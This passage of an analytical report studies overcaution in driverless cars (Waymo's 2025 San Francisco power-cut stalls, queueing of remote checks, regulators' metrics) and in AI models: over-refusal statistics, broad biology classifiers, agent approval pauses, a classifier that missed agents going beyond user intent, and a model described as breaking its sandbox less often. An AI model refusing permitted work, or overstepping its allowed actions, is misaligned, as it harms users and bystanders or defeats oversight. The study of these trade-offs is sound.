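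The answer could be different on motorways, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed difference. Hitting a stopped car at 60 mph involves 16 times as much energy as at 15 mph. Cummings makes a similar argument about driverless trucks, which could jackknife if they braked hard at full speed for something that wasn't there. The comparisons above exclude motorways, so they are little evidence that either trucks or cars are safe at those speeds.

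### Waymo makes its cars bolder

During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less politely. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two of them changing lanes together in a tunnel and another making an illegal U-turn in front of the police. A man who had just crossed in front of a Waymo at a crosswalk said it started accelerating as soon as he was clear, and he guessed that someone had changed the programming.

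Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One example was a delivery truck stopped in the road. A car may not cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and most people would cross the line to get round the truck, as Waymo's cars now do.

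So at least some of the earlier caution was a choice. Better prediction may have helped the cars move more confidently, but they didn't need it to cross lines they had previously been programmed not to cross. An insurer has to persuade each driver separately, and many will ignore it, whereas a company can change how a whole fleet weighs delay against risk with a software update. An update that made the cars too cautious or too aggressive would spread just as quickly.

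Waymo also had commercial reasons to care about some of the delay. One regular customer told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, and that she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. When a car gets stuck, its passenger loses time along with everyone behind it. In the threshold model, part of the bystanders' loss *d* then becomes a loss to the company, which gives it a reason to act more often. A company has less reason to worry about a driver behind the car who is surprised by a complete stop and bumps into it, because its passengers may barely notice the stop.

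The new settings may have shifted some of the risk to pedestrians, who now have less room for error, but the injury totals so far show no sign of this. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reports that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Together these figures imply a rate of about 0.6 per million in the miles added since December. This isn't a clean comparison of before and after, because the later total includes Atlanta and the cars were already driving more assertively for part of 2025. It also can't show whether people ran into the cars less often once the cars stopped hesitating. Still, a large increase in injuries would probably have shown up.

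### Did reporting or fault make the cars cautious?

Crash reporting probably doesn't make driverless cars stop needlessly. The federal order covered collisions regardless of who caused them, so a company that wanted a low count had a reason to avoid being hit from behind. Investigators learned of Zoox's overcautious braking from crash reports. Waymo also made its cars drive less cautiously while it still had to report injury crashes, which would be surprising if reporting were the main reason for their caution.

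The rules on fault could have more influence, since they usually put the blame on the driver behind. Cummings criticises the companies for being quick to blame rear-end crashes on "inattentive following". Teoh and colleagues used crash descriptions to judge 53 front-to-rear crashes involving any company's driverless cars, and thought the driverless car was or may have been the main contributor in seven. It was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53, so in at least four crashes it may have been mainly responsible without running into anyone. A company that pays only when it is legally at fault would have too little reason to prevent crashes like these.

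This explains why a company might tolerate needless stops, but not why it would program them. Fear of a single terrible crash may be a better explanation. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company that could lose its business if its car hits someone, but faces only a damaged bumper if its car is hit from behind, will choose to stop whenever it is in doubt. This incentive comes from how the public and regulators react to rare disasters, and it would exist even if nobody scored the cars continuously. No published evidence shows how much weight any company gave it.

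The cars' strict obedience to traffic law probably mattered too. Goodall cites journalists who saw test cars make complete stops that human drivers often skip. It is unclear whether the companies did this to avoid penalties, to satisfy regulators or because a written rule is easy to program. In late 2025 California police still had no way to cite a car without a driver, as Bindley notes, so tickets were not a strong deterrent then.

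Companies could settle much of this by publishing how often their cars brake hard or stop unexpectedly per mile, along with the dates of major software changes. Researchers could then check whether human drivers hit the cars less often after an update that made them less cautious. Only Waymo currently publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and nobody can compare the cars with unmonitored ones because the crash data comes from the monitoring reports.

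A rule change on 16 June 2025 might have offered a partial test. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so companies no longer had to report many minor collisions. If having to report them had affected how the cars drove, their behaviour might have changed after that date, and Waymo's cars did become noticeably bolder that year. But the change also removed many low-speed rear-end crashes from the federal data, so researchers can't use that data to tell whether those crashes became more or less common.

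## Driverless cars that stop: blocked streets, ambulances and what regulators count

A driverless car that blocks a street appears in the crash data only if something hits it, so the data leave out most of the people it delays. On the evening of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets across a large part of San Francisco. The company and the city have since published enough information to show how a sensible precaution led to the blockages.

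### How a power cut stopped the cars

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, the software requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and the car stays where it is until the answer arrives. The worker sends advice but doesn't take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, and the car then normally drives on.

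According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services, traffic lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers slowed down, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Fortune (2025) describes some cars that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

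Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area where a car was stopped for at least two minutes and couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, which means many of them must have stopped more than once.

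Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, while SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more. Waymo also says that some cars weren't stopped at a dark light but were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. It hasn't said how many, so the total of 1,593 stops is only an upper limit on the number caused by the confirmation checks.

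Waymo says it introduced the checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution" and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. They had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

### When a cheap check becomes expensive

Suppose a team of 20 people answers requests from 800 driverless cars, and each request takes one person a minute. The team can then answer 20 requests a minute. It has one person for every 40 cars, close to the 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars that Waymo reported at a city hearing in March 2026. The table shows what happens as the cars ask more often, assuming they space their requests evenly.

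| Driving time between a car's requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 7 | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 13 | 1 minute |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 20 minutes |

As long as each car drives for at least 40 minutes between requests, the team keeps up. If the interval drops to 30 minutes, ten times as many cars are standing still. Cars then join the queue faster than the team can release them, and the queue stops growing only when so many are stuck that the rest send just 20 requests a minute. With *N* cars, *D* minutes of driving between requests and *m* answers a minute, an overloaded system settles at

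*N* − *mD* stopped cars, each waiting *N*/*m* − *D* minutes

Real requests come in bunches, so a queue would start to form somewhat earlier than the table suggests.

A growing fleet has the same effect. If the fleet doubles to 1,600 cars, each making one request every 40 minutes, and the team stays the same size, the number of stopped cars rises from 20 to 800. A company that keeps the same checks as it adds cars can therefore go suddenly from no visible problem to gridlock.

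In a long queue, each request also delays other cars. A team of 20 finishes one request every three seconds, so if 400 cars are waiting, a needless request delays each of them by three seconds, or 20 minutes in total. The car that made the request also waits 20 minutes. If each car has one passenger whose time is worth $20 an hour, those 40 minutes cost about $13, not counting anyone in the traffic behind, compared with 33 cents for a check on a normal day.

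Suppose the check prevents a $100,000 crash whenever the car would have been wrong to go. The check is then worth making if the risk is above 1 in 300,000 on a normal day, or above 1 in 7,500 during the backlog. A car that requests a check at a risk of 1 in 100,000 is reasonably careful on a normal day but overcautious during the backlog, although its software hasn't changed. The same would apply to one person approving the actions of many AI agents.

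Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received, how long each took to answer or how many people were on duty. Its count of 7,000 crossings suggests that the average rate of requests was not very high. Even if the cars made all those crossings in the six hours before Waymo suspended its service, and asked for help every time, they would have sent about 20 requests a minute. A team of 70 taking a minute over each could have handled more than three times that many.

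Something else must have contributed. The crossings may have clustered around 5 p.m., answering each request may have taken much longer than a minute, or some cars may have sent repeated requests at the same light. Fewer than 70 people may also have been on duty, and they had to serve Waymo's other cities too. At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company can bring in more remote assistance when demand rises. Missy Cummings, who also criticised the cars' sudden braking, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote help.

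The queue also gets shorter if cars send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having lost power, which gives its cars the reason for the dark lights and makes them send requests less often. In the example, stretching the interval between requests from 20 minutes to 40 would free 380 of the 400 stopped cars without adding anyone to the team. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights.

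A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the software and the remote workers deal with each car separately.

### What the stops cost other people

San Francisco's transport agency collected the city's records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them affected the fire department directly:

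- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo in the way. They had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff rang the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue completely while firefighters were heading to a fire nearby. The city had already sent two messages telling driverless car companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 p.m. was still on hold at 5:53.

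Stalled Waymos also blocked seven of the city's public transport vehicles and delayed one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual at the time, although most of those were unrelated to driverless cars.

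The backlog of requests can't explain every blockage, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the backlog began. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which suggests that stopping new trips did little to free the cars already stuck.

SFMTA says its records can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. The records probably understate the number of incidents, because staff busy with the emergency didn't write everything down. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. In January 2026 its representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).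 That is consistent with the fire department's three cases, but one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's gives a total for the time that other road users lost. It depends heavily on how long each stop lasted. Suppose 400 cars an hour use a lane that could carry 1,200, and a stopped car blocks it completely. In two minutes a queue of 13 cars forms, which takes another minute to clear, and the drivers lose about 20 minutes between them. In ten minutes the queue reaches 67 cars and takes five minutes to clear, and they lose more than eight hours. If *q* is the flow of traffic, *c* the lane's capacity and *T* the length of the stop, the total delay is

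*qcT*² / 2(*c* − *q*)

The delay grows with the square of *T*, so a stop that lasts five times as long causes 25 times as much delay. If all 1,593 stops had blocked such a lane for two minutes each, other drivers would have lost about 530 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have lost about 13,000 hours. If an hour is valued at $20, the total loss would be about $11,000 in the first case and $270,000 in the second.

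These estimates are illustrative, and the true figure could fall outside them. Many stops probably blocked nobody, or left room for other cars to go round. But a junction handles fewer cars than usual when its traffic lights are out, so queues there take longer to clear. Waymo could narrow the range by publishing how long its cars obstructed traffic, but its representatives declined to give supervisors that information at the hearing, according to SFCTA.

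Even at $270,000, the time lost in one evening cost less than three junction crashes at the $100,000 each assumed above, and far less than the hundreds of injury crashes that Waymo's cars seem to have avoided. Needless stops on ordinary days could add up to much more, but there is no public total for them.

The blocked ambulance is more serious. The city's filing doesn't report what happened to the patient, but 40 minutes could easily be fatal for someone having a heart attack. SFMTA mainly worries that larger fleets in the future might block the routes out of the city after an earthquake.

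### Cars that froze and cars that drove on

On 1 March 2026 a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Austin stopped across a street near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, and after at least a minute the car drove into a parking garage. An ambulance service spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* said the car interfered only briefly and had no significant effect on patient care.

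In June an officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an incident that The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* also covers. The people waiting for help bore the risk in both cities, but neither account explains why the car stopped. It may have been too cautious, or it may have failed to interpret its surroundings, which would make it more like a robot frozen in a crowd.

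On 8 July Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a clear pattern of cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare exceptions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be the real target.

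The letter treats these failures as one problem, but only a car that stops or holds back can be overcautious. A car that drives into an emergency scene has taken a risk that it probably didn't detect. If a company responded to the letter by making its cars stop whenever they detected something unusual, fewer would drive into emergency scenes, but more would block the road outside them.

NHTSA's letter had little legal force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a call to action that sets no performance standard and asks companies to bring their solutions to meetings. NHTSA planned to schedule these meetings by the end of July. The agency did warn that it would use its enforcement powers against developers who failed to act.

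NHTSA has also started work on national performance standards for driverless cars and on new safety guidance, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The newsletter *Mid-Summer News* reports that the agency wants driving tests for driverless cars by 2028. In late July Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how the cars deal with first responders. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Congress is unlikely to pass federal standards for driverless cars in the current session.

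The most recent failures all involved cars that kept going. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The authorities said three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

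Days later Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries. Zoox has also recalled software, after driving into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire.

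The recall over hand signals makes the December checks look more reasonable. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some of the dark junctions. A car that treated such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop might have driven off while an officer was signalling it to wait. A remote worker who noticed the officer could have prevented that, so at least some of the checks were probably worth making.

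It also shows the risk in Waymo's remedy, which is to have its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Suppose a car's software scores how dangerous a junction looks from 0 to 100, and the car asks for help above 30. Raising the limit to 50 would reduce needless stops, but the car would also go ahead at a few junctions where an officer was telling it to wait. Reducing both errors requires software that recognises the officer more reliably. No published evidence links the November failures to the bolder driving Waymo introduced in 2025 or to its changes after the power cut.

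### What California counts

For years California's official figures included little about cars that stop. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and operate the cars, collected crash reports and counts of "disengagements", occasions when a test car's self-driving software switches off. The CPUC collected quarterly totals of collisions, citations, assaults, harassment and payouts. In comments that SFMTA submitted to the CPUC in 2023, the city's transport agencies complained that these requirements left "large gaps" in what regulators and the public knew.

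In November 2024 the CPUC changed its rules to define a "stoppage event" as a stop in which the car can't proceed without outside help and stays there for a set time. Companies must give monthly averages for stops of 30 seconds or more. For each stop of two minutes or more during passenger service, they must separately report how long it lasted and whether the car was blocking a traffic lane, a junction, a crosswalk, public transport or first responders. If a company sent somebody to the car, it must also report when they set out and when they arrived.

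Companies had to start recording two-minute stops on 1 January 2025, and the full rules applied from 1 April. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had asked the commission to count only stops in which somebody had to fetch the car. Under that rule, the power cut would have produced about 62 records instead of 1,593. Waymo and an industry association also argued that data on routine stops could mislead the public. Waymo's filing gives this argument some support, since ordinary traffic caused some of the 1,593 stops.

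In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that require companies to report hard braking, system failures and "vehicle immobilizations" (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department dropped disengagement reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). Those reports had included every precautionary or routine switch-off, so a company could improve its figures by telling its test drivers to take over less often.

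The table shows how each measure treats a car that waits ten minutes for remote advice and then drives on.

| Measure | When California has used it | Does it count the ten-minute stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash reports | Since 2014 | Only if there is a crash |
| Disengagements in testing | Until the 2026 rules | No, because the software stays on |
| CPUC stoppage events | Since 2025 | Yes |
| DMV hard braking | Under the 2026 rules | Only if the car braked hard |
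| DMV immobilizations | Under the 2026 rules | Probably not |

It is unclear how many of the stops in the power cut the new measure would count. The DMV's explanation links immobilizations to "manual intervention", which includes a person driving the car away or a remote driver supporting a car that has no steering wheel. If every immobilization requires such an intervention, the measure would miss more than 96% of those stops.

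None of these measures records how many people were waiting or for how long. The CPUC's comes closest, because it combines the length of the stop with what the car was blocking. But its two-minute threshold could lead a company that wants fewer stops on its record to respond to a car that has waited 110 seconds on an empty street before one that has just stopped outside a fire station.

Secrecy also limits the CPUC's data. Waymo treats its stoppage reports as confidential. It released the figures for the power cut voluntarily but warned that this set no precedent. San Francisco therefore can't find out how long the cars stood in its streets, or where. When the commission adopted the rules, it put off deciding whether companies could keep such data secret.

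The 2026 rules also cover how companies respond to emergencies. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify, from 1 July 2026, that staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The 31 calls that dispatchers made during the power cut lasted five minutes on average. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The DMV can immediately restrict a company's permit if its cars pose an "imminent hazard", a phrase the DMV used about Waymo in November.

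These rules target the most dangerous kind of delay, and they protect bystanders without requiring regulators to put a price on their time. But they would not have prevented the backlog in December, because a company could answer every emergency call within 30 seconds and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for remote advice.

### How far the old measures are to blame

Waymo introduced its confirmation checks when California was counting crashes and disengagements but not stops. A measure that leaves out stops should produce overcaution, and the cars did become overcautious once the queue of checks was long enough. At the March hearing about stalled cars, Waymo was still citing an 88% reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco, a figure that doesn't include the delays the supervisors were asking about.

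However, there is no direct evidence that the crash figures influenced the checks. A cautious engineer with no regulator to report to might well have asked for human confirmation at dark junctions in the early days. Waymo also had good reasons to avoid blocking streets, since it had to suspend service and apologise after its cars did so.

The timing also weakens the case against the old measures. By December 2025 Waymo had been reporting its stops to the CPUC for most of the year, and the checks were still in place. But the reports were confidential and the commission had set no limit on the number of stops, so this doesn't prove that counting stops makes no difference. Surgeons seem to respond more to public report cards than to private ones, and the same may be true of companies.

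A simpler explanation is that nobody noticed how close the system was to its limit. In the queue example, the interval between requests can shrink from two hours to 40 minutes while every stop still lasts a minute. Quarterly averages of crashes or stops would have looked fine until the night the system failed. A better warning came on 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency centre and dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted it.

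An emergency exercise could have exposed the weakness without stopping any traffic. In February 2026 San Francisco asked the CPUC and the DMV to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans with city agencies. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address.

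## AI assistants and agents: refusals, pauses and the people who bear them

AI systems can be overcautious in several ways. A model can decline a request, a separate filter can block it, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can stop and ask a person for approval. The user usually notices the refusal or delay, but other people who would have benefited from the user's work usually don't.

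### How training teaches a model to refuse

After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further on graded answers. If graders penalize harmful answers heavily and needless refusals only slightly, the model learns to refuse when in doubt, as the threshold model predicts.

A model can also misjudge which requests are doubtful. If most training requests containing the word "kill" are about hurting people, the model may refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process on her computer. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, collected harmless questions of this sort, and some models of the time refused many of them.

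Training a model to either answer fully or refuse causes further trouble, because many requests call for something in between. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It stopped training the model mainly to sort requests into allowed and forbidden, and graded the answers instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how a certain poison works, and the model's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each from 0 to 1. A full answer with doses might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so both get a reward of 0. An explanation of the symptoms and treatment that leaves out the doses might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. OpenAI calls this kind of answer a safe completion, and reported that training its models to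 give such answers made them both safer and more helpful than training them to refuse.

A partial answer also helps other people if it contains what the user needs to help them. But a nurse who needs the dose to judge whether a patient is in danger may get little from a partial answer. The grader sees only the conversation, so the patient's risk affects the reward only if the grader thinks of it.

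### Filters that block requests

Many developers also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the ones on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and block, creates training examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a biology request, a less capable model called Opus 5 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

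Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that an improved classifier refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while one from a year earlier had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. If 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them while flagging 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so 98% of its blocks are false positives.

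That needn't be overcautious. If each false positive costs a user $1, the filter uses about $53 of users' time for each dangerous request it stops, which is cheap if the request could have led to a weapon. But suppose the company widens the filter so that it catches one more dangerous request and blocks 100,000 harmless ones in total. The average cost is still only about $1,040 per catch, but the last catch cost $95,000. To tell whether a filter is too wide, a developer has to look at what the last widening achieved and what it cost.

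Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology filter very broad, because misuse could be catastrophic and a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were almost certainly harmless. In August 2026 the company introduced a narrower classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from this relative reduction. For example, the share of a group's requests that triggered a fallback could have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

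Anthropic also defines false positives more narrowly than this report has so far. It still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because they are "dual-use", meaning they could help make either a cure or a weapon. When the filter stops an honest drug developer from asking about a toxin, it is working as intended, so the block doesn't count as a false positive. A company using this definition could report no false positives while turning away every drug developer who asked.

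### Agents that stop to ask

Software agents can delete files, send messages and spend money, so developers often make them request approval first. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the pauses were therefore probably unnecessary, though some users may have clicked "approve" without reading, in which case the pauses delayed users without protecting anyone.

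Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that lets most actions through without asking the user for approval. In real use it wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, but it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

A low error rate per action can still interrupt most long tasks. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions and each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

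1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If an agent waits for a person after every alarm, a job started in the evening will usually be unfinished in the morning. An agent that tries a safer method instead may lose only a few seconds.

Asking also becomes harder as people run more agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer version of the model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. If a thousand agents each made one request an hour, and each request took a minute to answer, about 17 people would have to answer requests constantly. With fewer people, a queue would form, as it did for the driverless cars during San Francisco's power cut.

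There is little evidence about how these pauses affect anyone but the user. Nobody else is likely to care if an agent pauses while tidying a private folder, but if it pauses while repairing a public website, every visitor has to wait for the approval too.

### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

The older benchmarks are no longer very informative, because recent models pass almost all of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, on several collections of prompts. The table shows how the refusal rate varied between models.

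| Benchmark | Type of prompt | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest and CoCoNot | Harmless | At most 1.7% |
| FalseReject | Harmless, but chosen to be difficult | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Several others | Harmful | 59.7% to 98.4% |

FalseReject's prompts are meant to look dangerous, and ordinary requests seldom do, so its rates don't show that models refuse a third of what people ask them. But people in some jobs ask dangerous-looking questions all day. A toxicologist may be refused far more often than most users, and an average over all users would not show that.

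The same study distinguishes the model's own refusals from blocks by a separate classifier. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that earlier models tended to refuse, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Monitoring was clearly the main cause of these refusals, since the classifier is the monitor and accounted for about three-quarters of them. Researchers can't divide up a driverless car's needless stops in this way.

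Measuring only the model's own refusals can therefore be misleading. In the system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. That was probably true of those subjects, but Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked nearly all biology. A low refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Anthropic reported in the same document that the models had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, although changes to their instructions largely dealt with this.

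It also can't show whether a model still refuses what it should. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, therefore includes 15 extra prompts that any model ought to refuse. Each asks for usable steps towards an explicitly harmful goal and gives no defensive or medical reason. The researchers put every prompt to every model five times and expected refusals at least 95% of the time. Without such a check, a careless model would look better than one that can distinguish legitimate research from harmful requests.

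Some refusals have little to do with danger. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. They usually engaged with the reason for breaking the rule but refused anyway.

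Suppose a care home forbids staff to phone a resident's family without a manager's signature, and a resident is dying while the manager is away. If an assistant won't help a carer get round the rule, the family may arrive too late. However, a model usually has only the user's word that a rule is absurd, and some rules protect people who aren't in the conversation. The 75.4% figure is good evidence that models give too little weight to exceptions, but not that they should help everyone who asks for one.

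### Software that stays broken

Complaints about filters come mostly from the people whose requests were blocked. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that security researchers found Fable 5's filters stopped even routine code analysis. These users lose time themselves, but the delay also harms bystanders if a security flaw stays open longer and an attacker uses it against them.

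Some test results suggest how much a blocked defender might miss. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, or about 152 fewer. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

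When Fable 5.2 blocks a defender's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. That model is older than Opus 5.5, so the defender's disadvantage may be larger than these figures show. But the filters don't block all defensive work. Anthropic designed the filters on the previous version, Fable 5.1, to let people look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.2 still blocks writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A defender can therefore often find a bug but may struggle to prove that it is dangerous, and a busy software team may put off fixing it without that proof.

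No published study appears to have traced a blocked request to an unpatched flaw and then to a victim. Such a study would be hard to do because the victim of a break-in doesn't know that a stranger's request failed months earlier, and the defender may have found the bug some other way. The same filter also blocks attackers, so counting the people it harms is of little use without also counting those it protects.

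### Patients who never see the refusal

Patients can lose out in a similar way when a filter stops a doctor or a drug researcher. Before the August update, questions about symptoms and lab results often triggered Fable 5's biology filter, and Opus 5 replied instead. Anthropic said the update would also let Fable 5 give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. A patient was worse off under the old filter only if Fable 5 would have given better advice than Opus 5 and the doctor would have acted on it.

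Medical research involves larger stakes and longer delays. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter for toxins would probably flag work like that.

Refusing such requests can also save strangers' lives. Suppose a filter delays a drug by a month, and the drug would save 1,000 lives a year. The delay leads to about 83 deaths. Suppose the same filter also reduces the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000. It then saves 100 lives on average and is just worth having. If it reduces the chance by only 1 in 20,000, it saves 50 on average and is overcautious. Nobody knows these probabilities nearly that precisely, so it is very hard to show that a biology filter is too strict or too lax.

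Safeguards have a small measured effect on scientific work in general. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which agents carry out scientific research. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. But the average includes many tasks that no filter would affect, so it is a poor measure of the loss to a virologist.

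Filters can also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API produced a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback. Testers had to choose between measuring the model alone and measuring what a customer would get. This may also affect people who rely on independent tests to choose a model or judge its risks.

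Anthropic initially hid a safeguard in Fable 5 that limited help with developing advanced AI models, then agreed to make it visible after complaints. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. A hidden restriction is worse for users than a visible one, because those who don't know about it have no reason to try another model.

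### Looser safeguards for vetted organisations

A filter can't tell a defender from an attacker who types the same words unless it has information about who is asking. Anthropic therefore offers the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

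A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers want to use a model. Each defender would prevent $2,000 of harm to other people, and each attacker would cause $500,000. A vetting programme admits 60% of the defenders and mistakenly lets in 2% of the attackers.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
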